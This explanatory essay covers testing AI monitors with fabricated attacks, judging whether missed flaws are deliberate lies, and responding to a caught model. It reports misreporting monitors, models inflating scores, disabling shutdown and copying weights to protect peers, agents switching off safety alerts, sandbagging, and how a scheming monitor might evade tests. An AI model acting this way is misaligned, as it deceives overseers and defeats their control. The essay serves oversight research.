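# What to do when an AI monitor is caught lying about fabricated attacks

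## How an AI monitor is tested with fabricated attacks

An AI monitor is an AI model that reads another model's work and reports whether any of it looks harmful. AI companies now give a lot of internal work, including safety research and model training, to AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a code editor or a command line. An agent with that access could do serious damage if it were misaligned, meaning that it pursued aims that conflict with its developer's intentions. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes the usual precaution. Monitors read transcripts of the agents' work and flag suspicious activity for human reviewers, who examine it and decide how to respond.

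A monitor can fail because it does not understand what it is reading, or because it understands and reports the work as safe anyway. To find out how often a monitor fails, developers show it fabricated attacks, which are harmful-looking inputs they have written themselves (many researchers call them honeypots). Sometimes the monitor calls an attack safe when there is good reason to think it could tell otherwise. The developer then has to decide what to do with the monitor, and perhaps with the model behind it.

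*Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), from the Spanish-language technology outlet Diario TI, compared what the three companies had disclosed by the end of October 2026 and found that all three already use AI models to watch other AI models. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* (2026) describes the layers of OpenAI's system. Classifiers that need little compute first scan the agent's internal activity for warning signs. A second AI model then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, looking for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. If it finds something, an investigative agent reconstructs what happened. In this design, the monitor is the model that reads the conversation, and the monitored model is the agent being checked.

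### Why use a monitor that might be dishonest

The cautious choice of monitor would be a weak model. If a model clearly cannot plan and sustain a deception, its developer can treat its reports as sincere, even when they are wrong. *Catching AIs red-handed*, an essay from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, calls this trusted monitoring: a less capable model flags suspicious-looking actions for a human to audit. Anthropic's practice is similar in at least one respect, since its monitors are weaker than the models they watch, according to Diario TI.

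A weaker model may not be able to follow the work it monitors. Suppose an agent changes two files in a large program. Each change is harmless by itself, but together they let an outsider read private data. To catch this, a reviewer must keep both files in mind, know how the rest of the program uses them, and work out what an outsider could do. A model that could not have written the code may well be unable to do this. A developer would have to measure how much a particular weak monitor misses, but it seems clear enough that weaker monitors miss more, and the problem gets worse if agents improve while the monitor has to stay at a level its developer still trusts.

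Human reviewers alone do not solve this either, because they are slow compared with the agents. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's arrangements in October 2026, it found that human review was running days behind, according to Diario TI.

So there is a strong case for using a monitor about as capable as the agent it watches. But a model capable enough to understand a subtle attack may also be capable enough to deceive its developer about it. Such a monitor is called untrusted if nobody has established that it is honest. It may be entirely honest, but its developer cannot assume so. Models might also coordinate to undermine monitoring, which is a particular concern when the monitor and the agent are copies of the same model.

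### Why real attacks cannot serve as the test

The natural way to check a monitor would be to count how many real attacks it catches. That requires having a fair number of real attacks and knowing which pieces of work they are.

Neither condition holds. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, an overview of the company's methods, acknowledges that some consequential failures may be too rare to appear in routine traffic. In an example from Redwood Research, a model makes 1,000 attempts at something catastrophic over its whole deployment and cannot tell early deployment from late, and people carefully oversee everything in the first 0.25% of the deployment. The chance that at least one attempt falls in that stretch is about 92%, though the overseers might still fail to notice it. With ten attempts, the chance is only about 2.5%. Even 1,000 attempts would put only two or three, on average, in front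 of the overseers, far too few to estimate a monitor's success rate.

Labels are also a problem, because the monitor's failures are among the things it did not flag, and nobody reads most of those. If one code change in 100,000 were malicious, people would have to read about 100,000 approved changes, carefully enough to spot what the monitor missed, to find a single failure. OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity that passes its first layer of classifiers for further review, according to NDTV Profit, but another AI model does the next review, so the sample checks the classifiers and does not show whether the reviewing model is honest. Diario TI notes that Anthropic's automated review covers part of the traffic only by sampling, at a rate of 0.2%, and a set of real incidents from the company's cybersecurity evaluations was in that part.

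Cases that employees happen to find are not enough to test a monitor. OpenAI has reported that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had independently flagged, but GovAI objects that this means little if employees only notice the obvious cases. Subtle cases matter most for an untrusted monitor, because it could label an attack safe without anyone noticing.

Real incidents have some use in testing a monitor, and OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists recorded incidents alongside simulated attacks among its tests. In July 2026, agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to Diario TI, OpenAI claims that its current monitors, run on a replay of that incident, would have raised an alert more than 30 hours before the platform's systems were breached. A replay is a good check on whether the monitor would catch that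 particular attack, but it doesn't measure what share of attacks the monitor catches in general. To measure that, the developer has to make its own attacks.

### The test, step by step

**The developer writes an attack whose correct answer is known.** The simplest way is to add something harmful to a real piece of work. Redwood Research points out that modifying existing inputs takes fewer resources than building synthetic ones, and suggests that a developer could do it continually during deployment by converting some of the inputs as they arrive. With code, this means adding a security flaw to a working change. The developer knows the flaw is there because it put it there, and it can run the code to confirm that the flaw does harm.

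For longer tasks, the developer can have another model produce the attack. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how one research team did this (scheming means deliberately hiding misaligned aims in order to pursue them later). The team gave language-model agents ordinary tasks in real software environments, gave some of them a harmful side task as well, and collected 7,500 records of the agents at work. It labelled a record as scheming only if an automatic check of the environment confirmed that the agent had completed the side task, and as harmless if the agent had no side task. It discarded the records in which an agent had a side task but did not complete it, which were about 49% of the records with a side task.

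Filtering out failed attacks discards a lot of material, but if an agent received harmful instructions and did nothing with them, a monitor that reports its work as safe may be right. Keeping such records would make an accurate monitor look bad. However, the filter leaves only successful attacks in the test, and a developer would also want to know about failed attempts.

The same team used a second method in which one language model plays the agent and another plays the environment, so no real software is involved. This makes it easy to produce many kinds of misbehaviour for a single task, but a simulated environment is more likely to be wrong in some detail. GovAI warns that results on synthetic attacks are informative only if the attacks resemble real ones.

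The developer should mix the fabricated attacks with ordinary work so that it can count false alarms. A monitor that flagged everything would catch every fabricated attack but be useless, because reviewers would have to read all of the agents' output themselves. Including ordinary work also makes the test look more like the monitor's normal job. This matters because a monitor that can pick out the fabricated attacks could behave well on those alone. A model's recognition that an input is a test is called evaluation awareness. The developer usually has to assume that the ordinary work is harmless, but a flagged piece could be a real attack, so someone should look at it before counting it as a false alarm.

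A test of a monitor's honesty should record the monitor's own report, which can differ from the final outcome in a system with several layers. GovAI observes that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks but not how many of those attacks reach a human reviewer, and later filters can discard a transcript that a monitor flagged. GovAI wants companies to publish the number that reach a reviewer, which matters for judging whether the whole system works, but judging a monitor's honesty depends on what the monitor flagged. If a developer records only what reached a human, it may blame the monitor for withholding a warning that the monitor gave.

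The developer scores the monitor by the share of fabricated attacks it reported as harmful.

### Misses and lies

A monitor misses a fabricated attack when it reports the attack as safe, whatever the reason. The miss is a lie if the monitor recognised the attack, but in many misses it did not.

The monitor may lack the skill to see the flaw, or the monitored agent's account of its own actions may have misled it. Something like the second seems to have happened in an incident involving Anthropic's model Mythos 5. According to METR figures cited by Diario TI, a monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could see the model's reasoning and about 50% when it could not. Diario TI attributes the gap to reasoning that justifies an action, which can mislead the monitor. If that is right, the reasoning persuaded the monitor not to object even though it had enough information to do so,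 which is a serious weakness but not a lie.

Suppose a company uses an untrusted monitor to review changes to its code before they take effect. To test the monitor, the company fabricates 500 attacks by adding security flaws to ordinary-looking changes, and mixes them in with the real changes. The monitor reports 440 of the attacks as harmful and 60 as safe. It therefore has 60 misses and a score of 88%, the share of attacks it reported as harmful.

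The company then opens a new conversation with the same model for each of those 60 changes, without the monitoring instructions or the earlier report. It shows the model the code and asks directly whether the code has a flaw. In 50 of the 60 cases, the model finds the flaw the company had planted.

The score alone could not have revealed this. A monitor that tried its best and missed 60 attacks would also have scored 88%. If this monitor had also flagged the 50 flaws it later found when asked, it would have caught 490 of the 500 attacks and scored 98%. Finding a flaw when asked does not prove that the monitor recognised it during the review, because a pointed question can make a flaw easier to see. But the 50 misses are now suspected lies, and the company has to respond to them.

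### Three responses

The company can stop using the model as a monitor and replace it with an existing model or one that it trains for the purpose. Redwood Research calls stopping use of the model the simplest and most obvious response in a more serious case, where a developer catches its model trying to escape control.

The fabricated attacks come with correct answers, so the company can retrain the monitor on the ones it got wrong, rewarding it for reporting them as harmful. The same essay proposes a similar approach, in which untrusted monitors are trained further on cases where a developer has caught a model misbehaving.

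Alternatively, the company can treat the lie as evidence that the model is misaligned. It then investigates why the model gave false reports and reconsiders what else it allows the model to do. It may also try to turn the finding into legible evidence, meaning evidence that people outside the research team, such as the company's management or a government, can understand and find convincing.

### The model behind the monitor

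A model that works as a monitor may also do other jobs. Its behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and a developer can run many copies of the same weights at once under different instructions. One copy can review code while others write code, run experiments or answer customers. In Redwood Research's main example of catching a model, one instance of the model works as a programmer and another as a code reviewer.

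If the invented company's monitor is a model of this kind, the 50 suspected lies came from weights that the company also uses elsewhere. This does not mean that the other copies are doing harm. The essay distinguishes models that could initiate bad actions from models that merely fail to flag them, and so far the company has seen only failures to flag. Still, whatever led the model to give false reports could affect its other work, where the company may have no fabricated attacks with known answers for checking it.

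How much a finding about one model tells a developer about another depends on how closely the two are related. For most of the technical work that follows a catch, Redwood Research wants the model caught to be the one the developer has deployed or plans to deploy, not one trained in a similar way. Catching a similar model could be enough for a decision to shut down, for legible evidence or for general scientific understanding. If a company's monitor runs on the same weights as its coding agents, they are the same model. Taking the monitor off code review, or retraining only the copy that reviews code, leaves the coding agents' weights unchanged.

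## Telling a lie from a mistake

The invented company's monitor missed 60 of 500 fabricated attacks. In 50 of those 60, the same model found the planted flaw when someone asked about it directly. Deliberate lying would explain this pattern, but so would several other things, and the company can look for evidence of each.

| Explanation for a miss | What the company should see if it is right |
|---|---|
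| Inability: the monitor cannot see the flaw | It misses the same flaw on nearly every attempt, even in answer to a direct question |
| Debatable label: the monitor understands the code but does not count it as harmful | It describes the code accurately, and some human experts agree with it |
| Careless attention: the monitor could see the flaw but did not look hard enough | Results differ from one attempt to the next, and long inputs produce more misses |
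| Leniency towards work like its own | It misses more flaws in code that it or a related model wrote, and it overrates that code in harmless respects too |
| Recognition that the attack is fake | Misses cluster in the least realistic attacks |
| Obedience to something in the prompt | Misses disappear when the company removes the text in question |
| Deliberate lie | Misses depend on what the report would lead to, or on whether anyone seems likely to check it |

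The developer can easily forget that the answer key it wrote might be wrong. Suppose a fabricated attack makes a program write customers' email addresses to a log file. Running the code would confirm that it does this, but a reasonable reviewer might not call it harmful, because plenty of real programs do the same. The developer could mix the changes the monitor missed with harmless ones, ask a few engineers who have not seen the answers to judge them, and drop any attack they disagree on.

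A monitor might also see the flaw, conclude that the change is a staged exercise that nobody will ever run, and call it safe because it believes that is the right answer. Or it might approve the change because a comment in the code claims that the security team has already approved it. If it recognised the attack and still reported the change as safe, the report is a lie in the sense used so far, but a lie that follows an instruction is weak evidence that the monitor has aims of its own. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) reserves the term "strategic deception" for systematic attempts to cause a false belief to bring something about. This is the deliberate lie in the table, and it is the case the company has most reason to worry about.

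### How many misses an honest monitor would make

The honest miss rate is the share of fabricated attacks that a monitor doing its best would still miss. Suppose the company estimates it at 5% by testing the attacks on a similarly skilled model that it has better reason to trust. An honest monitor would then miss about 25 of the 500, with a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 5, so anything from 15 to 35 misses would be unsurprising.

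A single miss therefore doesn't prove that the monitor lied. Sixty misses are about seven standard deviations above the expected number, and if each attack were an independent trial, an honest monitor would miss at least that many less than once in a billion tests.

That figure is evidence only against the hypothesis that the monitor does its best and has a 5% chance of missing each attack. A careless or lenient monitor could easily miss 60. The 5% is also only an estimate. If the attacks were harder than the company thought and the true honest miss rate was 12%, the company should expect 60 misses.

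If a model can point to 50 of the 60 flaws when asked about them directly, inability is a poor explanation for most of the misses. The answers do not prove intent, though, since the question itself may have drawn attention to the flaw.

The calculation also assumes that the 500 trials are independent. Suppose the company wrote only 50 different attacks and made ten versions of each by changing file and variable names. A monitor that fails to understand one version will probably fail on the other nine. If it always failed on all ten, the 60 misses would amount to six failures out of 50, where an honest monitor would average 2.5. The chance of six or more is about 4%, which is suspicious but far more likely than one in a billion.

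### From misses to a probability of lying

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine this evidence with what the company believed beforehand. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds of lying after the evidence = odds of lying before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the monitor is lying, divided by its probability if the monitor is not lying. Suppose the company initially thinks there is a 10% chance that its monitor is lying, which is odds of 1 to 9. If the pattern of misses is 5 times as likely if the monitor is lying as if it is not, the odds become 5 to 9, a probability of 36%. If it is 20 times as likely, the odds become 20 to 9, or 69%.

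"Not lying" includes every other explanation in the table, and some of them make 60 misses quite likely. The ratio is therefore much lower than if the only alternative to lying were an honest and attentive monitor, when it could be in the millions. For example, the pattern might have a 25% chance of appearing if the monitor is lying, the same chance if it is careless or lenient, and practically no chance otherwise. If careless and lenient monitors make up 20% of the possibilities without lying, the pattern has a 5% chance of appearing without a lie, and the ratio is 5. If they make up only 5%, the ratio is 20. So the company can learn a lot about whether its monitor is lying by investigating whether it is careless or lenient.

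Near-copies can make the evidence look stronger than it is here too. Suppose the company decides that each of the 50 suspected lies is only 1.2 times as likely if the monitor is lying as if it isn't, and multiplies the 50 ratios. The product is about 9,100, which raises a 10% prior to 99.9%. That would be right only if each miss were separate evidence. If one habit of the monitor, such as trusting a certain kind of comment, produced all 50, the later misses add very little to the first few. Fifty misses on unrelated kinds of flaw would be more informative, but even those could share a cause, such as an instruction in the monitor's prompt.

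### How often AI judges misreport

The 10% prior was an assumption, and the result is sensitive to it. With a likelihood ratio of 20, a 2% prior gives a posterior probability of 29%, and a 30% prior gives 90%. The closest things to a measured prior come from studies of AI judges that favour their own output and of models that misreport to protect another model.

Self-preference, the tendency to favour one's own output, is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may really be better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model could correctly prefer its own answers to a much weaker model's every time and still look biased by the early measures. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) avoided this problem by using tasks with known answers, and found that much of the preference was deserved. Judges still sometimes favoured their own wrong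 answers, particularly on problems they were bad at solving, but did so less when they reasoned at length before giving a verdict. That looks more like limited skill or effort than dishonesty.

Some favouritism remains when quality is held fixed. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how different judges ranked the same answers to medical questions. Judges ranked answers from their own model family 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.31). Without the written marking criteria, seven of the eight judges still favoured their own answers.

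The size of the effect varies widely between judges. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a ratio to measure how much judges over-credit related models, where 1 means no favouritism. Judges from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families mostly scored between 0.9 and 1.4, but GPT-5 reached 11.91 on a set of coding problems. On health questions, the two Llama judges graded related models more harshly than others, with ratios of 0.72 and 0.78.

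*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant measurements for monitoring. It tested ten models on code review and on actions such as sending emails. The models rated the same action either in a fresh conversation or in the conversation where they had just produced it. They tended to rate their own actions as safer and more correct when they had just produced them in the same conversation. In one setting, a monitor became five times more likely to approve code that the model had written under the influence of malicious comments planted in the files. In some cases, Claude Opus 4 rated the risk of leaking a confidential document as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but as 0 when it had just leaked the document itself.

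The bias also made the ratings less useful for telling good code from bad. The researchers measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh conversation but fell to between 0.89 and 0.92 when the model rated code it had just written. It stayed at 0.99 in the same formats when another model had written the code.

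If the company's engineers wrote the flaws and pasted each change into a fresh conversation, this bias probably does not explain the 60 misses. It could well explain them if the company had used the monitor's own model to generate the attacks and had asked for the review in the same conversation. Khullar and colleagues conclude more generally that failures resembling collusion can arise in models that are very unlikely to be scheming, so finding one may not be decisive evidence of scheming.

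The evidence is mixed on whether naming the author affects a model's ratings. In the same experiments, stating that the model itself or another model had written some insecure code typically moved the average rating by less than half a point out of ten. But *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as someone else's, whatever the real source. The judges showed no self-preference when they judged blind. The task had no right answers, so labels may have influenced the scores more than they would when the code contains an actual security flaw.

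*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes evidence of deliberate misreporting from an experiment by computer scientists at Berkeley and Santa Cruz. The researchers gave seven leading models the job of assessing another model, or managing its files, at a fictional company. Doing the job faithfully would lead to the other model being shut down. Nobody told the models to prevent this, but all seven tried to protect the other model at significant rates. One method was to inflate its scores to keep it above the shutdown threshold. In some cases, a model graded accurately when it thought people were watching and adjusted the scores when it thought they were not.

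The rates Kahn gives are for other behaviours. In 99.7% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of a model it had worked well with, and Gemini 3 Pro copied another model's weights elsewhere in up to 97%. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly refused the task openly instead, which would be much easier for a developer to deal with. The researchers do not know why the models did this, but suggest role-play and an overly broad idea of harm among the possible reasons.

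A team at Google DeepMind had reported shortly before that similar self-preserving behaviour in earlier experiments almost disappeared once the prompts stopped stressing the importance of the model's goal. Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley work, told Kahn that her prompts contained no such language. Even so, her scenarios made it quite plain that an honest report could lead to a shutdown, which an ordinary code review does not. A prior of 10% seems too low if the monitor has information that its report could get another model shut down, and may be too high if it only sends code back for repair.

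### Why the transcript cannot settle it

Suppose an agent is writing code for an AI company and uses a library function that passes commands to a database. Neither the function nor the agent checks the commands for hidden instructions, so an outsider could take over the database. The agent had written in its private notes that the missing check was a great opportunity to escape. The code alone could be an ordinary oversight, but the notes make this a clear case of intentional misbehaviour.

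One model can fail a test by mistake while another gives the same wrong answers on purpose, and the two transcripts may match word for word. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, use this example to argue that intent is a property of the relation between an agent and its actions, not of a transcript. They treat statements about a model's intentions as shorthand for predictions about how it will behave in other situations.

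This is even more true of a monitor, whose whole transcript may be one line reporting no problem. To tell a lie from a mistake, the company needs to know what the same monitor would have reported in slightly different circumstances, and reading that line more carefully won't reveal this.

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind recommend this approach and illustrate it with a dog that whines at the door as though it needs to go out, then plays in the garden. The dog may understand that it is fooling its owner, or it may simply have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who is obviously sceptical, habit is the better explanation. Similarly, a monitor may habitually approve a certain kind of change because approval earned reward during training, without intending to mislead anyone.

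### Checks that separate the explanations

The easiest check is to run the review again with nothing changed. If the misses were random lapses of attention, with every attack having the same 12% chance of getting past the monitor, a second run would miss only about seven of the original 60. If it misses 55 of them again, random lapses of this kind are not the explanation. Reruns also help show whether the direct questions made a difference. If an unchanged second review catches most of the 60 flaws, the second look was enough and the questions may have added nothing. Reruns are less useful for telling inability from lying, since both can produce the same misses every time.

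Next, the company can keep the code the same and change one other feature of the input at a time. It can name a different author, delete a reassuring comment, shorten the surrounding material or make the change look more like the company's real work. Khullar and colleagues found that stated authorship had little effect, so the company should also vary whether the code appears in the monitor's own earlier output. It should choose the features in advance, because if it tries 20 irrelevant ones, about one will appear to matter at the usual 5% significance level.

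A monitor that approves more flaws when the author is a copy of itself could be lenient, or it could be protecting the copy. To tell these apart, the company could keep the author fixed and change the consequences. For example, it could tell the monitor in one version that an engineer will repair any flagged change, and in another that the company will retire the model that wrote it. If the monitor is only lenient, there is no reason to expect its miss rate to change, but if it is lying to protect the author, it should miss more flaws in the second version. The statement about retirement may look like part of a test, so finding no difference would not be very reassuring.

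As a control, the company should ask the same question about changes with no planted flaw. An answer about a flawed change should count as a success only if it names the planted flaw. If the model claims to find something wrong with most harmless changes, its 50 successes mean less. The model may also have recognized the 10 flaws it did not report, because a monitor that lied in the review could lie again when asked directly.

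A model's beliefs can also vary with the prompt. When Smith and colleagues told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very difficult to talk Gemini out of this, and took that as a sign that its belief had really changed. If a monitor's instructions say that a team's code has already been audited, the monitor may sincerely believe the code is safe, then see the flaw in a new conversation without those instructions. The company should therefore keep the original monitoring instructions when it repeats the direct question.

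Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning is the most informative evidence if the company has it. Reasoning that identifies the flaw and plans to hide it is among the clearest evidence of lying. A monitor's reasoning can also support an innocent explanation, for instance if it says that the change is obviously a test or that the security team has approved it. The absence of a plan to deceive is weaker evidence, because stated reasoning does not always reflect what produced the answer, and a more capable model might learn to leave such plans out.

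### How much a lie detector adds

A lie detector here is a classifier that estimates whether a model's answer is deceptive, often from the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it produces the answer. Testing one requires a model that definitely believes the opposite of what it claims. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute found limited evidence that the models in seven earlier collections met this condition. They trained 13 new models whose written reasoning shows the hidden belief. One, for example, reasons that the user is female and chooses French word endings to match, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked.

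The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it correctly passes. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On models prompted to lie, three detectors that used activations or answer probabilities had median scores between 0.81 and 0.85. On models trained to lie, those scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. A fourth detector, an AI judge that read the written reasoning, scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the lie.

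A detector with a balanced accuracy of 0.65 and equal error rates for lies and honest answers has a likelihood ratio of 0.65 ÷ 0.35, or about 1.9. If the prior probability of a lie is 10%, an alarm from this detector would raise it to only 17%. With a balanced accuracy of 0.82, the ratio is about 4.6 and the alarm would raise the probability to 34%. An earlier detector reportedly caught at least 96% of lies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest answers, but Cooney and colleagues found an error in how its threshold had been set and corrected the 96% to 73.2%. The corrected rate would still give a likelihood ratio of about 73 if it carried over to a real monitor. Given what happened with the trained liars, the company should not assume that it would, and the figure would mean even less if the company had trained the monitor against the detector.

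Detectors can also confuse honesty with obedience, which is a problem because obedience is one of the explanations the company wants to rule out. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) gave models simple questions with a formatting instruction, such as to put the answer in square brackets. They supplied a correct answer that broke the instruction and a wrong answer that followed it. All but one of the earlier detectors did worse than guessing, with AUROC values between 0.03 and 0.39 on Llama 3.3 70B, because they mostly tracked whether the answer complied. If the company's monitor approved a flaw because its prompt told it to, such a detector might well rate the false report as honest. A new detector that the researchers trained on examples of this kind got every such case right, though they expect there are other confusions they have not found.

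Combining several methods does not guarantee a good result. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team prepare five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests, and asked a second team to find those two. After 160 person-hours, the second team had classified only one of the five correctly. It had missed one of the underperforming models and wrongly flagged the other three, whose odd but harmless behavior looked suspicious. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

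The first team had designed the innocent models to cause false alarms, so a company's own record might be better than this. To find out, the company could build a few monitors that are honest but careless, lenient or too obedient, run the same checks on them, and count how often the results would have led it to conclude that they were lying. It could then use that count to estimate the probability of such evidence from a monitor that is not lying, which it would otherwise have to guess when applying Bayes' rule.

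## Treating the lie as evidence of misalignment

If the company concludes from these checks that at least some of the 50 suspected lies were deliberate, it needs to know what to expect from other deployments of the same weights.

Whatever aim led the monitor to lie could also affect how the model behaves in these other jobs. The monitor was instructed to report flaws, so an aim that made it hide them more likely came from the weights, which every copy of the model shares, than from its instructions. If the monitor approved insecure code to protect the model that wrote it, a copy that grades other models might inflate their scores for the same reason. If it was trying to get the flaws into the company's systems, a copy that writes code could put them there itself.

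How far the company should generalise from the lies depends on what they have in common. If the monitor lies only when an honest report would get a model retired, the company should worry wherever it uses the monitor's underlying model to judge other models, but perhaps not in customer service. A monitor that lies because its training rewarded quick approvals might behave well in jobs where nobody rewards approval. At first the company won't know why the monitor lied, so it should suspect every copy of the model until it has tested them in their own jobs. To test a coding agent, for example, it could put a password the agent doesn't need in a file the agent will read, and see whether the agent uses it.

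OpenAI faced a similar question in October 2026, after its agents interfered with an internal monitoring system during two coding tasks. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026), the company was assessing whether such cases were signs of a wider tendency to avoid monitoring, and did not yet have a satisfying explanation for them.

### When a fake attack is real evidence

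A monitor's lie about a fabricated attack can fairly be held against it, even though the attack endangered nobody, provided that the monitor believed the attack was real. The lie shows what the monitor does when it thinks it has found an attack. Similarly, if a customs officer waves through a suitcase that he believes is full of cocaine, his employer learns what he does when he thinks he has found drugs, even if the police had filled the suitcase with flour.

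If the monitor believed the attack was a staged exercise or a game, the lie is much weaker evidence about its aims. The company would still want to fix the behavior, because the monitor could mistake a real attack for an exercise.

A model with hidden aims would also have a reason to be honest about anything it recognised as a test. Suppose it thinks an attack is real with probability q, gains G from a successful lie about a real attack, and loses C from a lie about a test. Lying benefits it only if q × G is greater than (1 − q) × C, so q has to exceed C ÷ (C + G). If C is nine times G, the monitor should lie only when it is more than 90% sure that the attack is real. Real monitors may not calculate like this, but if one that did lied about a fabricated attack, the fabrication must have been very convincing. A cautious schemer might therefore never lie about a fabricated attack.

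The company can check this by looking at which attacks the monitor lies about. It could mix the fabricated attacks with real changes, ask people to guess which are fabricated, and rank the attacks by how often they fool people. If most of the lies concern crude attacks that everyone recognizes as fabricated, the monitor may have been playing along. If most concern attacks that nobody can tell from real work, it looks more as though the monitor lies when it thinks the lie will matter. The company should compare only attacks whose flaws the model finds when asked, since the flaws in realistic attacks may also be harder to find.

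The lie is also weaker evidence of misalignment if the company had to search hard for an input that produced it. A heavy search can turn up strange inputs, such as strings of random tokens (the pieces of words that models read), and Redwood Research does not know how to tell whether these reveal scheming or merely trick the model into it. The 500 attacks in the example avoid this problem because engineers based them on ordinary changes and wrote them before they knew how the monitor would respond. If they had rewritten one change 10,000 times until the monitor approved it, the approval would be much weaker evidence.

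### Whether the company has caught its model

The company can apply the definition in Redwood Research's 2024 paper *Catching AIs red-handed*, under which a model is caught if the developer can demonstrate inputs on which it takes catastrophic actions far more often than it would if it were not looking for opportunities to do so. The developer must also have deployed the model or plan to deploy it, and a monitor in daily use meets that condition.

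The monitor's 12% miss rate is only 2.4 times what the company expected from an honest monitor, and many innocent faults could produce it. Repeated tests of single inputs would give the company better evidence. For example, it might run the original review of one of the 50 attacks another 100 times and find that the monitor approves the change in 96 of them. It might then ask the model directly about the same change 100 times and find that it names the planted flaw 97 times. Inability and random lapses cannot easily explain both results, but leniency or obedience could, so the company would need to rule those out before treating this as a catch.

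Redwood Research's definition also requires catastrophic actions. Approving a change that writes email addresses to a log file does not qualify, however often the monitor does it, but approving one that would give an outsider control of the computers holding the model's weights might qualify. A company that wants its test to be able to produce a catch should include some attacks this serious.

Even then, the monitor has only failed to report something. In Redwood Research's example of a clear catch, the reviewing copy's failure is accompanied by overt acts by other copies that nobody could attribute to carelessness. A fabricated attack produces only the failure, and a report of "no problem" has many innocent explanations. Tired human reviewers, for example, often approve bad code. An agent that copies its own weights to an outside server has to take several deliberate steps, which have few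 innocent explanations.

The essay recommends ensuring that a model cannot escape without doing something clearly intentional. "Escape" here means any harm that is hard to reverse, such as the model copying out its weights. A company could apply the same idea to monitoring by requiring each report to answer specific factual questions, such as which outside inputs reach the database and where the code checks them. The monitor could then let an attack through only by writing something false that an engineer can check. The questions would probably also help an honest monitor by directing its attention. The company would have to ask them about every change, because asking them only about fabricated attacks would reveal the test.

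Even a clearly deliberate offence would not prove scheming. Redwood Research accepts that a model might do harm on purpose for a less alarming reason, but considers the plausible alternatives pretty concerning too. For example, the monitor might be imitating a deceptive AI from the fiction in its training data, with no long-term plan. A company that relies on the monitor to approve real code would still have reason to worry.

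### Keeping the evidence before changing the model

The company may never find out why the monitor lied if it starts with the obvious response, retraining the monitor on the attacks it lied about.

The company should begin by saving the monitor's exact weights, instructions and complete inputs, the settings that control randomness in its output, and all of its reports and written reasoning. Copies of the suspected model may help run the company's computers, so they should not be able to edit any of these records. OpenAI recommends keeping agents' transcripts in tamper-proof form, such as in write-once storage, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

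Saved records also let a developer test later safeguards on earlier events. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI used recorded activity of this kind to replay the Hugging Face attack. Redwood Research suggests saving some activations as well as the text, so that a developer can run an improved detector on old cases. Storing activations for one layer and one token in every 1,000 might take about 25 times as much space as the text alone.

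Once the records are safe, the company can rerun the review on the saved weights to see how often the monitor repeats the lie, and then look for similar lies. Redwood Research calls this second step proliferation, in which the developer starts from one example of bad behaviour and makes small changes to the input to find others. The earlier checks varied the input to tell a lie from a mistake, and the same method can show in what other situations the monitor lies. If the monitor still lies when the engineers rewrite the program in another language, but stops when the flaw is in a program that nobody uses, the difference is a clue to the lie's purpose.

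A scheming monitor would benefit from noticing that the altered inputs are fake and behaving well on them. Redwood Research expects this to be hard, because an input with one small change looks very much like the one the monitor lied about. A monitor that became honest whenever something looked slightly unusual would also report many of the real attacks it would otherwise let through.

The company can also show the model the evidence and ask it to explain itself. A confession is weak evidence on its own, because current models can be pressured into admitting to lies they never told. An explanation is more useful if the company can test it. For instance, if the model blames a comment for the approval, the company can delete the comment and see whether the model still approves.

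Real changes that the monitor approved are already running in the company's systems, and some may contain flaws it detected but did not report. Redwood Research proposes applying improved monitoring to past actions and, to save computing power, rechecking only the 10% that a trusted model rates most suspicious. A model other than the monitor should do the rechecking, and people should read the worst cases.

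### Why a repeatable lie is worth more

Retraining changes the weights, so the model that told the lies then exists only as a saved copy. Redwood Research points out that a retrained model may behave well on the exact input where it was caught but still misbehave just as often overall, because small changes in the weights can alter which inputs trigger misbehavior. The model might also learn from the training examples which safeguards the developer uses. If it does misbehave less often, the developer will have fewer chances to catch it.

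These warnings apply to retraining weights that are also used for other work. If the company retrains only the monitoring copy, it can keep studying the other copies. Saving a copy of the old weights helps in either case, but the company cannot assume that what it learns from them applies to the new ones.

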